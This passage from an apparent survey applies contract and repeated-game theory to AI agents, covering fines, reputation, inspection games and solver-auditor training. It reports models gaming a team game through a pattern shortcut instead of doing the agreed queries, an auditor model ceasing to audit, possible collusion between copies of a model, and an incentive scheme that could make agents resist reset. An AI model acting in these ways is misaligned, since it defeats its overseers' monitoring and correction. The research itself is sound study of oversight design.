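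Limited liability may rule out a fine of that size. Legros and Matsushima found that when liability is limited, efficiency depends only on the average amount members can pay, not on how liability is divided among them. A rich member can pay a poor one a fixed sum in advance, which gives the poor member money to lose without changing either's incentives. But the rich member may then refuse to sign, and according to the abstract, the division of liability does matter once each member must be willing to take part.

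A monitor that reports only "pass" or "fail" can't show which of two agents shirked if shirking by either makes failure more likely. Recording the reason for a failure is often an easy improvement. In a larger group, the designer has to check that the evidence can distinguish the agents in every pair, and a group of ten has 45 pairs. Holmstrom found that competition between agents is useful only for extracting information, such as whether bad luck affected everyone, so it is not a substitute for better evidence.

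It must also be possible to tell each agent's deviation from its compliance. Dütting and colleagues give the general condition for a single agent: no mixture of other actions should produce the same results at a lower average cost. Suppose a contract requires a medium-sized model that costs 2.5 and succeeds 70% of the time. An agent that uses a large model (cost 3, success 90%) and a small one (cost 1, success 50%) equally often also succeeds 70% of the time, but at an average cost of 2, so no payment based on success can make the medium model its best choice.

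### Language models in a team game

The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, which Dane Malenfant introduced in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turns Holmstrom's problem into a text game. In the basic version, two agents each have a list of options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one. The game has three steps:

1. Each agent either answers a simple question of its own for 0.35 points or pays 0.10 to query the other's hidden danger.
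2. An agent that queried can post an anonymous warning.
3. Each agent picks an option from its own list. It earns 0.15 for picking the best safe one, and each earns another 0.50 if both do so.

If the agents find the best safe option only when warned, and use warnings correctly, the payoffs are:

| | B queries | B answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| A queries | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| A answers its own question | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

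Mutual querying and mutual answering are both equilibria, so this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent should query only if it thinks the other is at least 90% likely to query too.

At higher query costs, the game becomes Holmstrom's problem. Team success is worth 1 point in total, which the agents can divide in different ways. A query costs *k* and gives up the 0.35, so it pays only if the agent's share of that point is at least

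0.35 + k.

When *k* is 0.20, each agent needs a share of 0.55, for a total of 1.10, but the agents have only 1 to divide. Mutual querying would still leave both better off, with 0.45 each instead of 0.35.

To test the threshold, Malenfant scripted the partner to query and varied the cost and the tested model's share. Each model made 3,015 decisions, 45 for each of 67 combinations of cost and share. The table compares the predicted threshold with the share at which each model began to query more than half the time. It also shows how often models queried when querying lowered their own payoff.

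| Model | Average error in threshold | Queried at its own expense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.013 | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 0.024 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.030 | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | no threshold | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | no threshold | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron followed the incentive almost perfectly. Opus did so near the threshold, but often queried when its share was well below it. Fable understood the payoffs as well as Sol did, yet nearly always queried. It usually explained that it would not accept a small private gain that led the other agent to an unsafe choice.

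When Fable played the whole game without a scripted partner, it queried only 26.7% of the time at a cost of 0.10 and 5.6% at 0.15, and the pair never succeeded. This suggests that Fable may need a contract to do its part. However, many of its replies also broke the required format, so the failures were not all choices to save effort.

The scripted experiment shows whether a model acts on an incentive it can read. The prompt stated both payoffs, and the partner's response was certain. Deployed agents would have to estimate their payoffs and guess what other agents will do, and their owners may have real money at stake. The experiment also had no contract to accept and no fines for shirking, and the game was too short for agents to build reputations.

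Unscripted games with larger groups show why a joint failure is weak evidence against any one member. In groups of ten, Sol queried 96% of the time, but the team succeeded in only 68.9% of games because a single missing warning made it fail. A typical failure therefore involved one or two agents that hadn't queried. A contract that fined all ten would impose nearly nine tenths of its fines on agents that had queried.

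### Good results without the agreed work

A team's success can be as misleading as its failure. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own attempts and scores and then rewrites its instructions, to improve Muse's results. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but Muse almost stopped making the queries that the game was meant to encourage, which fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The new instructions exploited a pattern that Malenfant had built into the game. The option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so Muse could skip the query and pick the option with the second-highest value. An agent that does this can also answer its own question, and so earn 1.00 per game instead of the 0.55 it gets when both agents query.

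Malenfant then changed the pattern without changing the instructions. Team success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on the visible values, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one. Muse with its original instructions succeeded in 89.1% of the first kind of game and 100% of the second, so the games were not too hard for it.

Opus provides the clearest comparison. GEPA produced three sets of instructions for it, and each achieved 100% success in the original game. One set made Opus query every time, while the other two made it almost never query. An enforcer that saw only the results could not have told them apart. After each change to the pattern, Opus still succeeded every time with the instructions that made it query, while its success rate with the other two sets fell to 12.5% and then zero.

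If a contract requires only good results, Muse's shortcut is not a breach while the pattern lasts. If it requires agents to check for hidden dangers, the shortcut is a breach, but it does not show in the results until conditions change. By then, the agent may already have been paid.

A designer can make results more informative by testing agents on cases that look identical but have different hidden facts. Malenfant's training method, CREDIT, uses four versions of each case, and no rule based on visible information can solve all four. It also replays each game with and without the query, and gives credit only if querying improves the outcome in every version. Muse and Opus then queried and succeeded every time under all three patterns. But the method requires controlling the hidden facts and replaying events, which an enforcer can rarely do outside a simulation.

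The enforcer could instead pay for each query, since the game logs them. That would separate agents that query from those that guess, but it would not ensure that the queries help anyone. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, queried 77.8% of the time, but only 9.2% of cases had a correct warning followed by the right choice. A contract for this work would also need to cover the warning, which the enforcer can check against the hidden fact after the game.

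## Enforcing a contract through repeated dealings

A fine works only if an enforcer can collect it. Agents that expect to deal with each other many times can instead punish a breach by refusing to cooperate in the future. False alarms do more damage under this arrangement, because a breakdown in cooperation hurts both agents, while a fine only moves money between them.

### Ending cooperation for good

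Adding 2 to each payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes mutual cooperation worth 1 to each agent and mutual defection worth 0. An agent that defects alone gets 2 and its partner gets −1, so an agent still gains 1 by defecting.

The agents play this game repeatedly with discount factor δ, which reflects both their impatience and the chance that the dealings end. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, δ is at most 0.9. Repetition can sustain cooperation only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they know, they will defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to lose. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. A contract with a fixed end date therefore needs some other penalty.

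Suppose the payoffs above are averages, so an agent can't work out the other's action from its own result. After each round, both see a public signal, which is bad with probability *q* if both complied and *p* if one deviated. Both agents plan to cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever.

1. **Value of complying.** Let V be the total discounted value of the plan to one agent. It gets 1 now, and cooperation survives with probability 1 − q, so V = 1 + δ(1 − q)V. This gives V = 1 ÷ [1 − δ(1 − q)].
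2. **Value of deviating once.** The agent gets 2 now, but cooperation survives only with probability 1 − p. The total is 2 + δ(1 − p)V.
3. **Comparison.** Complying is at least as good if δ(p − q)V ≥ 1. The left side is the extra chance of losing the relationship multiplied by what it is worth.
4. **Threshold.** Substituting V from the first step gives

δ ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + p − 2q).

δ must be at least one half with a perfect monitor, and at least two thirds with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.05.

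A plan that meets the threshold can still lose much of the value of cooperation. A false alarm ends cooperation after 20 rounds on average, and the agents get nothing from then on. At δ = 0.9, V is about 6.9, which is equivalent to 0.69 per round instead of the 1 they would get if cooperation never ended. More patient agents lose a larger share because they care more about the rounds after the breakdown, and at δ = 0.99 the plan is worth 0.17 per round.

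With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.05, the threshold is 1, so no δ below 1 deters defection. Even very patient agents can't value the relationship at more than 20, the average number of rounds before a false alarm. Deviating raises the chance of losing it by 0.05, an expected loss of at most 1, which is no more than the agent gains. In general, *p* must be more than twice *q*. A fine of just over 20 could deter defection with the same monitor, because wrongful fines between two agents cancel out on average.

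Agents can compensate for a weak monitor by judging many rounds together. A test that counts bad signals over about 150 rounds can catch constant defection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. But the next verdict may be 150 rounds away, so deterrence requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.9965 per round. An agent that defects in only a few of the rounds is harder to deter.

### Temporary punishment

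The agents can reduce the damage by punishing for a limited time. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this arrangement in cartels. The members agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but each sees only the market price, which may be low because a member overproduced or because demand fell. When the price drops below a trigger level, all members return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

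In the model's equilibrium no cartel member cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The members know this but must fight the price war anyway, because a member that expected the others to skip it would overproduce. Two AI agents with a contract would also be tempted to excuse an apparent breach that both believe didn't happen.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both agents defect for *T* rounds after a bad signal and then start again. The punishment is long enough if

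δ(1 − δ^T) ≥ (1 − δ) ÷ (p − 2q).

The last three columns of the table assume that δ is 0.9.

| *p* | *q* | δ must be at least | Value per round if punishment is permanent | Shortest *T* that works | Value per round with that *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 3 | 0.98 |
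| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | none below 1 | – | none | – |

Shorter punishment recovers most of the loss, but it doesn't lower the threshold for δ. If an agent is too impatient to be deterred by permanent punishment, temporary punishment won't deter it either.

### The best that agents can attain

*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a general method for finding which payoffs are attainable. Each agent is promised a future payoff that depends on the signal, and the promised payoffs must differ enough across signals to deter deviation. The promises must also be credible. A set of payoffs is *self-generating* if the agents can achieve every payoff in it using only promises from the same set, and every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff.

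Take *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.05 and δ = 0.9 again, and measure values per round. Suppose the plan promises 0.909 after a good signal and 0.707 after a bad one. Then:

- complying is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 0.909 + 0.05 × 0.707) = 0.909
- deviating is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.909 + 0.6 × 0.707) = 0.909.

The agent has no reason to deviate, and complying produces exactly the 0.909 specified in the plan. The agents can deliver the 0.707 by holding a public lottery after each bad signal. With probability 7/9 they continue as before, and with probability 2/9 they stop cooperating forever.

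This lottery uses only the best and worst values available. Pearce and his co-authors call this a "bang-bang" property and show that optimal plans can have it, which greatly reduces the number of plans a designer must consider. Reserving the harshest punishment for the most telling evidence also helps. In a 1992 survey quoted in yyasuda's *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), Pearce explained that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly is generally less efficient, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

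Pearce and colleagues also give a procedure for computing the attainable values. It starts with a range that is certain to contain them, in this example 0 to 1, and repeatedly discards the values that the remaining promises can't support. The top of the range falls to 0.991, then 0.983, and eventually settles at 0.909.

If the agents always punish and forgive together, the most they can get from this signal is

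1 − q ÷ (p − q).

δ doesn't appear in this formula, so extra patience doesn't help once the agents are above the threshold. The loss of 0.091 is the same as when a platform keeps the fines, because in both cases a false alarm destroys value that neither agent gets back.

### The folk theorem

Agents can do better if the signal shows which of them is more likely to have deviated, because the plan can then punish that agent and compensate the other. For example, if the client finds factual errors in a report, the agent that collected the facts might do more than its share in the next few rounds while its partner does less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total payoff in a round is 2 when both agents cooperate, 1 when only one does, and 0 when neither does, so this punishment wastes less than a breakdown in cooperation.

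Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that, under certain conditions, sufficiently patient agents can attain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these include payoffs as close to 1 as they like, despite false alarms.

The conditions concern what the public signals reveal:

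- Each agent's possible actions must change the probabilities of the signals in ways that no combination of its other actions could imitate.
- For any two agents, the signals must be able to distinguish a deviation by one from a deviation by the other. This is the pairwise identifiability that fines between agents also need.

As with fines, a pass-or-fail signal can't meet the second condition. *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin*, yyasuda's (2010) summary of the paper, gives the rule of thumb that most games have a suitable plan if there are at least as many possible signals as the two agents have actions in total. That means four signals for two agents with two actions each, although three can be enough, as in the report-writing example. Recording why a job failed may therefore help more than making the agents more patient.

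The theorem is a limit result, so it doesn't establish how patient the agents must be in a particular case. Dealing more often raises the discount factor δ, but this doesn't help if each round then produces proportionally weaker evidence of breaches. Permanent mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, so a designer has to get the agents to expect cooperation instead.

Some agreements require agents to act at random. If two agents agree that each will check a random fifth of the other's files, skipping any one file is consistent with the agreement, so no single action proves a breach. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trigger with a statistical test of whether the actions match the agreed frequencies, and proves a similar theorem for patient players. The theorem allows the players to ignore extreme runs of luck whose probability shrinks towards zero.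 One of the paper's two versions protects only against stationary deviations, such as always checking a tenth of the files, so an agent that changed its behaviour over time might evade it.

### When each agent sees a different signal

Everything so far depends on a public signal. When each agent relies on its own logs, monitoring is private, and the agents have no common record for deciding when to punish.

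Suppose each agent cooperates until it sees a bad signal about the other, and the two signals err independently. After the first round, A sees a bad signal about B. If B is following the plan, the signal is a false alarm, and B will probably cooperate again because it has a 95% chance of having seen a good signal about A. With *p* = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, A expects a total payoff of about 5.3 from cooperating and 3.0 from punishing, so it ignores the signal. But if B expects A to ignore bad signals, B can safely defect. A public signal avoids this problem because A knows that B has seen it too and is about to stop cooperating.

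Economists have found several ways around the problem. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima showed that patient players can recover much of the folk theorem by publicly reporting what they saw. An agent has no reason to lie if its payoff doesn't depend on its report. In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found a solution that works without communication when signals are nearly accurate. Each player randomises in a way that keeps the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so neither needs to guess what the other saw. In 2022, Takuo Sugaya extended the folk theorem to private monitoring much more generally.

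Agents would have to calculate and follow these strategies exactly, so publishing one shared log is usually simpler. If the agents can't share a log, they can share reports. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies language-model agents in a game where a donor can give up an amount *c* so that another agent gains *b*, and the recipient then posts a public message about the donor. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least *c*/*b* and recipients report truthfully. A recipient that gained by lying would have to face a penalty for it.

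### Cheap replacement and new names

The threat of losing a relationship deters an agent only if it can't start a new one under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models people on the internet, but an AI agent's owner can replace it at least as easily as a person can change pseudonyms. In the model, random pairs play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in this section. Everyone can see the full record of each identifier, and a fixed share α of players leaves each round and is replaced by newcomers.

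If players can't change their identifiers, they can sustain full cooperation, apart from occasional mistakes, by all defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If new identifiers are free, a player can defect, take another name and return as a trusted newcomer.

The remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them, and a player that changes its name has to pay again. If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), established players must defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. Honest newcomers pay too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. In a large population with rare mistakes, the average value per round is

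1 − α ÷ (2 − α),

which is about 0.95 when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better, provided that α is below 0.3. That rules out agents that exist for only one or two jobs.

An entry fee can replace the dues. It wastes nothing if the platform returns the money to the players, but it may be too high for some agents and too low to deter others. In one of the paper's examples, a fee matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones, so a fee that deters the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out. The paper's preferred solution, which restores full cooperation, is an identifier that each person can obtain only once in each community, without revealing who they are.

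A once-only identifier has to belong to an AI agent's owner, who could otherwise get new identifiers by creating more agents. An owner with several identities could also cheat under one and keep the others' records clean.

### Whether the agent or its owner values the future

δ describes whoever decides whether to comply. An owner may expect to stay in business for years while its agent is trained to maximise the score on one task at a time. That agent gives later rounds no weight, and the threat of losing them won't deter it. As with fines, it may be the owner that responds, by choosing a different model.

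*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, November 2026) proposes a system meant to give the agent itself something to lose. The system records an agent's identity, length of service and verified performance, and uses the record to allocate computing resources and permissions. It releases part of the agent's pay, in computing credits, only if the agent stays for a minimum number of reviews. Resetting the agent erases its standing.

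Su's main theorem gives the lowest discount factor δ at which the agent will work hard if one verified failure ends its bonuses for good. The proof assumes that the agent always loses the relationship if it shirks and never does if it works hard, but a hard-working agent can also fail. If working hard is worth 1 to the agent and shirking is worth 2, Su's formula gives a threshold of 0.5, the same as for a perfect monitor. Suppose instead that shirking leads to a verified failure with probability *p* and hard work does with probability *q*. The threshold then rises to two thirds when *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.05, and to 1 when *p* falls to 0.1 and *q* stays the same. Su's conclusion that persistence can substitute for monitoring is therefore true only if the monitor is good enough.

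The evidence that length of service works as an incentive is also weak. In Su's simulation, removing it from the system lowered the return on computing costs by only 0.1%. Su explains that pay and checks were already enough to make the simulated agent work, and says the most important follow-up is a test with weaker incentives.

Su also ran 240 trials with two real language models. Telling them that their "bonus and continued employment" depended on success had no detectable effect. Under a fixed computing budget, the success rate was 90% without the message and 87% with it. The models faced no actual consequences, so the trials tested only the effect of a verbal threat.

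If such an incentive did work, an agent that values its continued operation would also have a reason to resist being shut down or reset, as Su acknowledges. The proposed safeguards include giving new agents little authority and making resets easy for the operator. A designer can avoid much of the risk by attaching the record to the owner, which loses business when its agent cheats but doesn't need that particular agent to keep running.

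### Memory and language models in repeated games

A trigger strategy needs very little memory. If punishment is permanent, an agent only has to know whether a bad signal has ever occurred, and if it is temporary, the agent only has to know how many rounds of punishment remain. The enforcer can store this information and show it to the agents, so they don't need long transcripts.

Long transcripts may even discourage cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much history language models could see, from none to the last 80 rounds, in four social dilemmas with a discount factor of 0.99. It reports that longer recall weakened the models' intention to cooperate. A high discount factor and a long memory are therefore not enough to sustain cooperation if a model doesn't use what it remembers in the way the theory assumes.

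When actions are visible, language models can play repeated games well. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered models in a tournament against 240 established strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models did about as well as the best strategies, and sometimes better. They retaliated, forgave, and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, however, repeated play was less effective than contracts at promoting cooperation.

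A designer also can't assume that models will behave like people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models with fixed and changing partners, and every model's cooperation rate differed from the human rate. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which pairs people with GPT-5.2, cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 was unforgiving and ignored the probability of another round. An unforgiving agent would permanently stop cooperating after any false alarm, and an agent that ignored the chance of another round would not respond to δ. Because GPT-4 is an old model, a designer should test the model in use for both behaviors.

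Few experiments add noise to the signals. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) comes close. In it, language models play a repeated *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperating pays best if enough others do it too, and they see public reports of one another's choices, some of which are corrupted. The game can show how false reports damage trust but not whether the threat of punishment deters cheating, because an agent gains nothing by defecting when enough others cooperate. Testing deterrence would require a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with false alarms at the measured rate, to see whether the agents both punish and resume cooperation as planned.

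Copies of the same model may also cooperate because they are similar. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told nine models how similar their opponent was to them in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. This cooperation doesn't require future dealings or monitoring, but it depends on the agents treating the similarity score as accurate, and it was much harder to achieve with more than two players. It could also undermine a contract if two copies cooperate to cheat the customer who hired them both.

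## Deciding how often to inspect, and keeping the inspector honest

When a monitor's evidence is too weak for fines or lost business to deter a breach, the designer can pay for better evidence. An inspection is a costly check that reveals more about what an agent did, such as rerunning some of an AI provider's answers on the model it advertised. Inspecting everything is usually too expensive, so the designer has to decide how often to inspect and then make sure the inspector does the work.

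### Trading higher pay for inspections

*Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) studies a principal that can check which action an agent took. The principal names the action it wants and commits to inspecting with a certain probability. It promises to pay the agent if the task succeeds, unless an inspection shows that the agent took a different action. The agent never pays a fine, so the scheme works even if the agent has no money.

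In the paper's example, success is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent has three options:

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Cost of checking for this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 0 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Moderate work | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Full work | 7/20 | 1 | 1/10 |

The principal can secure full work with or without inspections:

- **Never inspecting.** If the payment is *w*, full work earns the agent *w* − 7/20 and moderate work earns it *w*/2 − 1/10. Full work is at least as good only if *w* is 1/2 or more, so the principal pays 1/2 and keeps 1/2.
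- **Always inspecting.** An agent that does anything less than full work gets nothing, so the payment only has to cover the 7/20 that full work costs. The principal keeps 13/20 and spends 1/10 on the inspection, which leaves 11/20.
- **Inspecting with probability 3/7.** The principal still pays 7/20. Moderate work now brings in 7/20 × 1/2 × 4/7 = 1/10 on average, exactly what it costs, so the agent gains nothing by it. The principal keeps 13/20 − 3/70 = 17/28, or about 0.61.

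The figure of 17/28 is slightly too high for the numbers in the table. An agent that does no work still succeeds one time in ten, so under the random scheme it earns 7/20 × 1/10 × 4/7 = 1/50 on average, while full work leaves it with nothing, so it would do no work. The figure is correct if an idle agent never succeeds, and that assumption doesn't change the other two results. With the table's numbers, the best random scheme inspects one time in three and pays 3/8. Each option then leaves the agent with 1/40, so it is willing to do full work, and the principal keeps 71/120, or about 0.59, which is still more than it keeps with certain inspection.

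In this example, inspections help the principal but lower the two parties' combined earnings. Without inspections, the agent earns 0.15 and the principal 0.50. If inspection is certain, the agent earns nothing and the principal 0.55, so their total falls by 0.10, the cost of the inspection. If the agent could afford an opening payment of, say, 0.10 to the principal, both would prefer a contract with no inspections. Inspections raise the total only if they secure better work than payments based on results would.

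What the inspector looks for also matters. In this example, confirming full work costs a tenth as much as checking for either alternative, and it exposes any deviation. Ezra and colleagues show that checking other actions alongside the agreed one adds nothing. Likewise, confirming that a provider ran the agreed model may be easier than testing for every possible substitute.

Inspecting at random can be worth more than inspecting with certainty, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of possible actions. A computer can find the best random scheme quickly if adding a check never costs more when the inspector is already doing others. Ezra and colleagues prove that no efficient method exists for a broader class of inspection costs.

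### Why very rare inspections look free

The principal seems able to do even better by inspecting very rarely. Suppose it inspects one job in 1,000, pays 350 if the inspection confirms full work, and pays nothing otherwise. An agent that does full work earns 0.35 per job on average, which covers its cost, and an agent that does anything else earns nothing. Inspections cost the principal 0.0001 per job, so it keeps 0.6499.

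If the principal inspected one job in a million and paid 350,000, it would keep even more. Each cut in the inspection rate brings it closer to the 0.65 it would keep if inspections were free, but it never reaches that amount, so no scheme is best.

Saig and colleagues find the same problem when a customer hires an AI provider and can pay to inspect its output more closely. Their Theorem 5.1 shows that if the customer can commit to any inspection probability and any payment, no optimal contract exists unless the customer could do just as well without paying for inspections.

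Nobody would accept such a contract in practice. An agent that did 100 jobs under the 350 scheme would have a 90% chance of earning nothing. The principal would need 350 in reserve for a job worth 1 to it. The principal would also have a strong reason to cheat, because falsely reporting that the random draw had not selected a job for inspection would save it 350.

Saig and colleagues prove that either of two restrictions is enough to guarantee that an optimal contract exists:

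- An inspection can lower the agent's pay but never raise it. This rules out the payment of 350, because the agent would have to receive at least as much without an inspection.
- The customer can't commit to an inspection probability. It must then be willing to inspect when the time comes, and it would never choose an inspection that obliged it to pay 350.

Ezra and colleagues adopt the first restriction, since their principal can only withhold a payment it has already promised.

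Theorem 5.4 in the paper by Saig and colleagues shows that random inspection can't secure any action that a contract with fixed inspection rules couldn't. Even without the two restrictions, random inspection saves the customer at most the cost of inspecting every output. The example from Ezra and colleagues fits this limit. Always inspecting leaves the principal with 0.55, while the vanishing scheme approaches 0.65, and the difference is the 0.10 cost of an inspection.

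### When the inspector makes no promise

All the random schemes so far assume that the principal inspects as often as it said it would. But if the agent complies, an inspection costs money and finds nothing, so the principal would rather skip it. An agent that expects this has no reason to comply.

Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*. Agarwal and colleagues apply it to a *solver*, an AI model that answers questions, and an *auditor*, a second model that decides whether to send an answer for checking. In the simplest version, a check always reveals the truth. The following numbers illustrate it:

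- The solver gains 0.5 from a breach, such as a persuasive wrong answer. This is its *temptation*.
- A failed audit costs the solver 2 compared with passing. This difference is the *penalty gap*.
- The auditor earns 1 for catching a breach, pays 0.2 for every audit, and loses a further 0.3 if the answer was fine.

In the table, the solver's payoff comes first, measured against what it gets for a compliant answer:

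| | Auditor audits | Auditor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Solver complies | 0, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Solver breaches | −1.5, 0.8 | 0.5, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the solver complies, the auditor prefers not to audit. If the auditor doesn't audit, the solver prefers to breach. If the solver breaches, the auditor prefers to audit, and if the auditor audits, the solver prefers to comply. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

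1. **Audit rate.** If the auditor audits a share *x* of answers, a breach earns the solver 0.5 − 2*x* on average. Complying earns 0, so the solver is indifferent when *x* = 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25%.
2. **Compliance rate.** If the solver complies on a share *c* of answers, an audit earns the auditor 0.8(1 − *c*) − 0.5*c*. Not auditing earns 0, so the auditor is indifferent when *c* = 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 62%.

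Doubling the penalty gap to 4 lowers the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves compliance at 62%. If the larger penalty made the solver comply more often, audits would lose money and the auditor would stop auditing, so the solver would start breaching again. Because there are fewer audits, the share of answers that contain a breach and are not audited rises from 29% to 34%.

This result is known as the "paradox of penalties", and Agarwal and colleagues don't present it as new. To raise compliance, the designer has to change the auditor's payoffs rather than the penalty. If catching a breach earned the auditor 3 instead of 1, compliance would be 85%. If an audit cost 0.05 instead of 0.2, compliance would be 73%.

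Unreliable audits must be more frequent to deter breaches. If an audit fails 60% of breaches and 5% of compliant answers, the auditor must audit 0.5 ÷ (0.55 × 2) = 45% of answers to deter the solver. Paying the auditor more can also backfire if it collects the reward for every answer that fails, including compliant ones. With a reward above 9.7, the auditor would audit every answer and the solver would always comply, so every reward the auditor collected would come from a false accusation.

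These figures are a guide to the incentives and may not predict what trained models do. Training changes behaviour gradually, and the rates may keep cycling instead of settling at 62% and 25%. People also depart from the theory in laboratory experiments. According to Agarwal and colleagues, inspectors inspect less when punishments are higher, as predicted, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

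### How a commitment to inspect changes the result

Now suppose the auditor announces that it will audit 26% of answers and can't go back on this. A breach would then lose the solver 0.02 on average, so the solver always complies. With a penalty gap of 4, committing to audit 13% is enough. The larger penalty halves the auditing needed for full compliance, as in Becker's argument for severe punishment.

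The audit rate no longer depends on what the auditor expects to find. Announcing a strategy and committing to it is usually called *leadership*, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that it applies naturally to inspectors.

But the auditor loses 0.5 on every audit of a compliant solver, an average of 0.13 per answer when it audits 26% of them. It therefore has an incentive to audit less often than it promised, and someone has to cover its losses. The contract can remove the auditor's choice by selecting answers through a random draw that neither side controls. The draw should happen after the solver has finished its work, so the solver can't predict which answers the auditor will check.

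If agents can see when an audit happens, they can check whether the auditor audits as often as it promised. This is harder when audits are rare. If an honest auditor promises to check 1% of an agent's work, the agent still has a 37% chance of seeing no audits in 100 tasks. With a promised rate of 26%, it would be almost impossible for an honest auditor to go 100 tasks without an audit.

Inspections can sometimes follow a predictable schedule. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, consider an ongoing relationship in which compliance lasts but can change at random times, depending on the agent's effort. The agent can report its own lapses. They find that the principal can achieve the highest possible compliance with regular, predictable inspections, which it suspends while the agent reports that it is out of compliance. A fixed schedule also lets the agent notice immediately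 if the principal misses an inspection. Fixed dates could suit a condition that someone has to maintain, such as a server's security settings, but not a choice the agent makes afresh on each task, because the agent could breach whenever no inspection was due.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

In their coding experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether changing the rewards during training could keep both the solver and the auditor doing their jobs. Both models were copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote one test meant to make a faulty program fail or declined to object.

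A controller chose among eight sets of rewards and penalties. After each of 80 rounds of training, it measured how well the pair did on other tasks and favoured the sets that had worked best. It scored a correct program as 1, a fault the auditor caught as 0.5, a refusal to answer as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and a fault the auditor missed as −1.

The researchers compared this method with three alternatives. The *hallucination rate* is the share of all tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program.

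| Training method | Final hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last two rows give the 52% reduction mentioned earlier. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.75% with changing rewards and 84% for the pair trained on rewards of 0 or 1, a reduction of 32%.

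Oversight collapsed in the run with fixed default rewards because the auditor had less to gain from checking the solver's work as the solver improved. In a test partway through training, the auditor declined to object 99.7% of the time, so most of the remaining faults went unnoticed. The same incentive makes auditors stop inspecting in the inspection game. This result doesn't confirm the paradox of penalties, however, because none of these comparisons changed only the solver's penalty.

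Much of the improvement with changing rewards came from the solver declining to answer. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99% of its programs were wrong, compared with 85% when they forced it to answer every problem, so its refusals were well chosen. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems than the pair trained on rewards of 0 or 1, and it did worse than the untrained model by the controller's own scoring. A customer that gives attempts more weight than this scoring does might prefer one of the alternatives.

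The main comparison also used one training run per method, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The researchers could run every program to find out whether it worked, but an enforcer often has no such test for other kinds of work.

### Testing the monitor with planted breaches

A monitor paid a flat fee has no reason to look for breaches. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a random share of the answers the monitor approves to a more reliable judge, such as a person, and penalising the monitor for any breach the judge finds.

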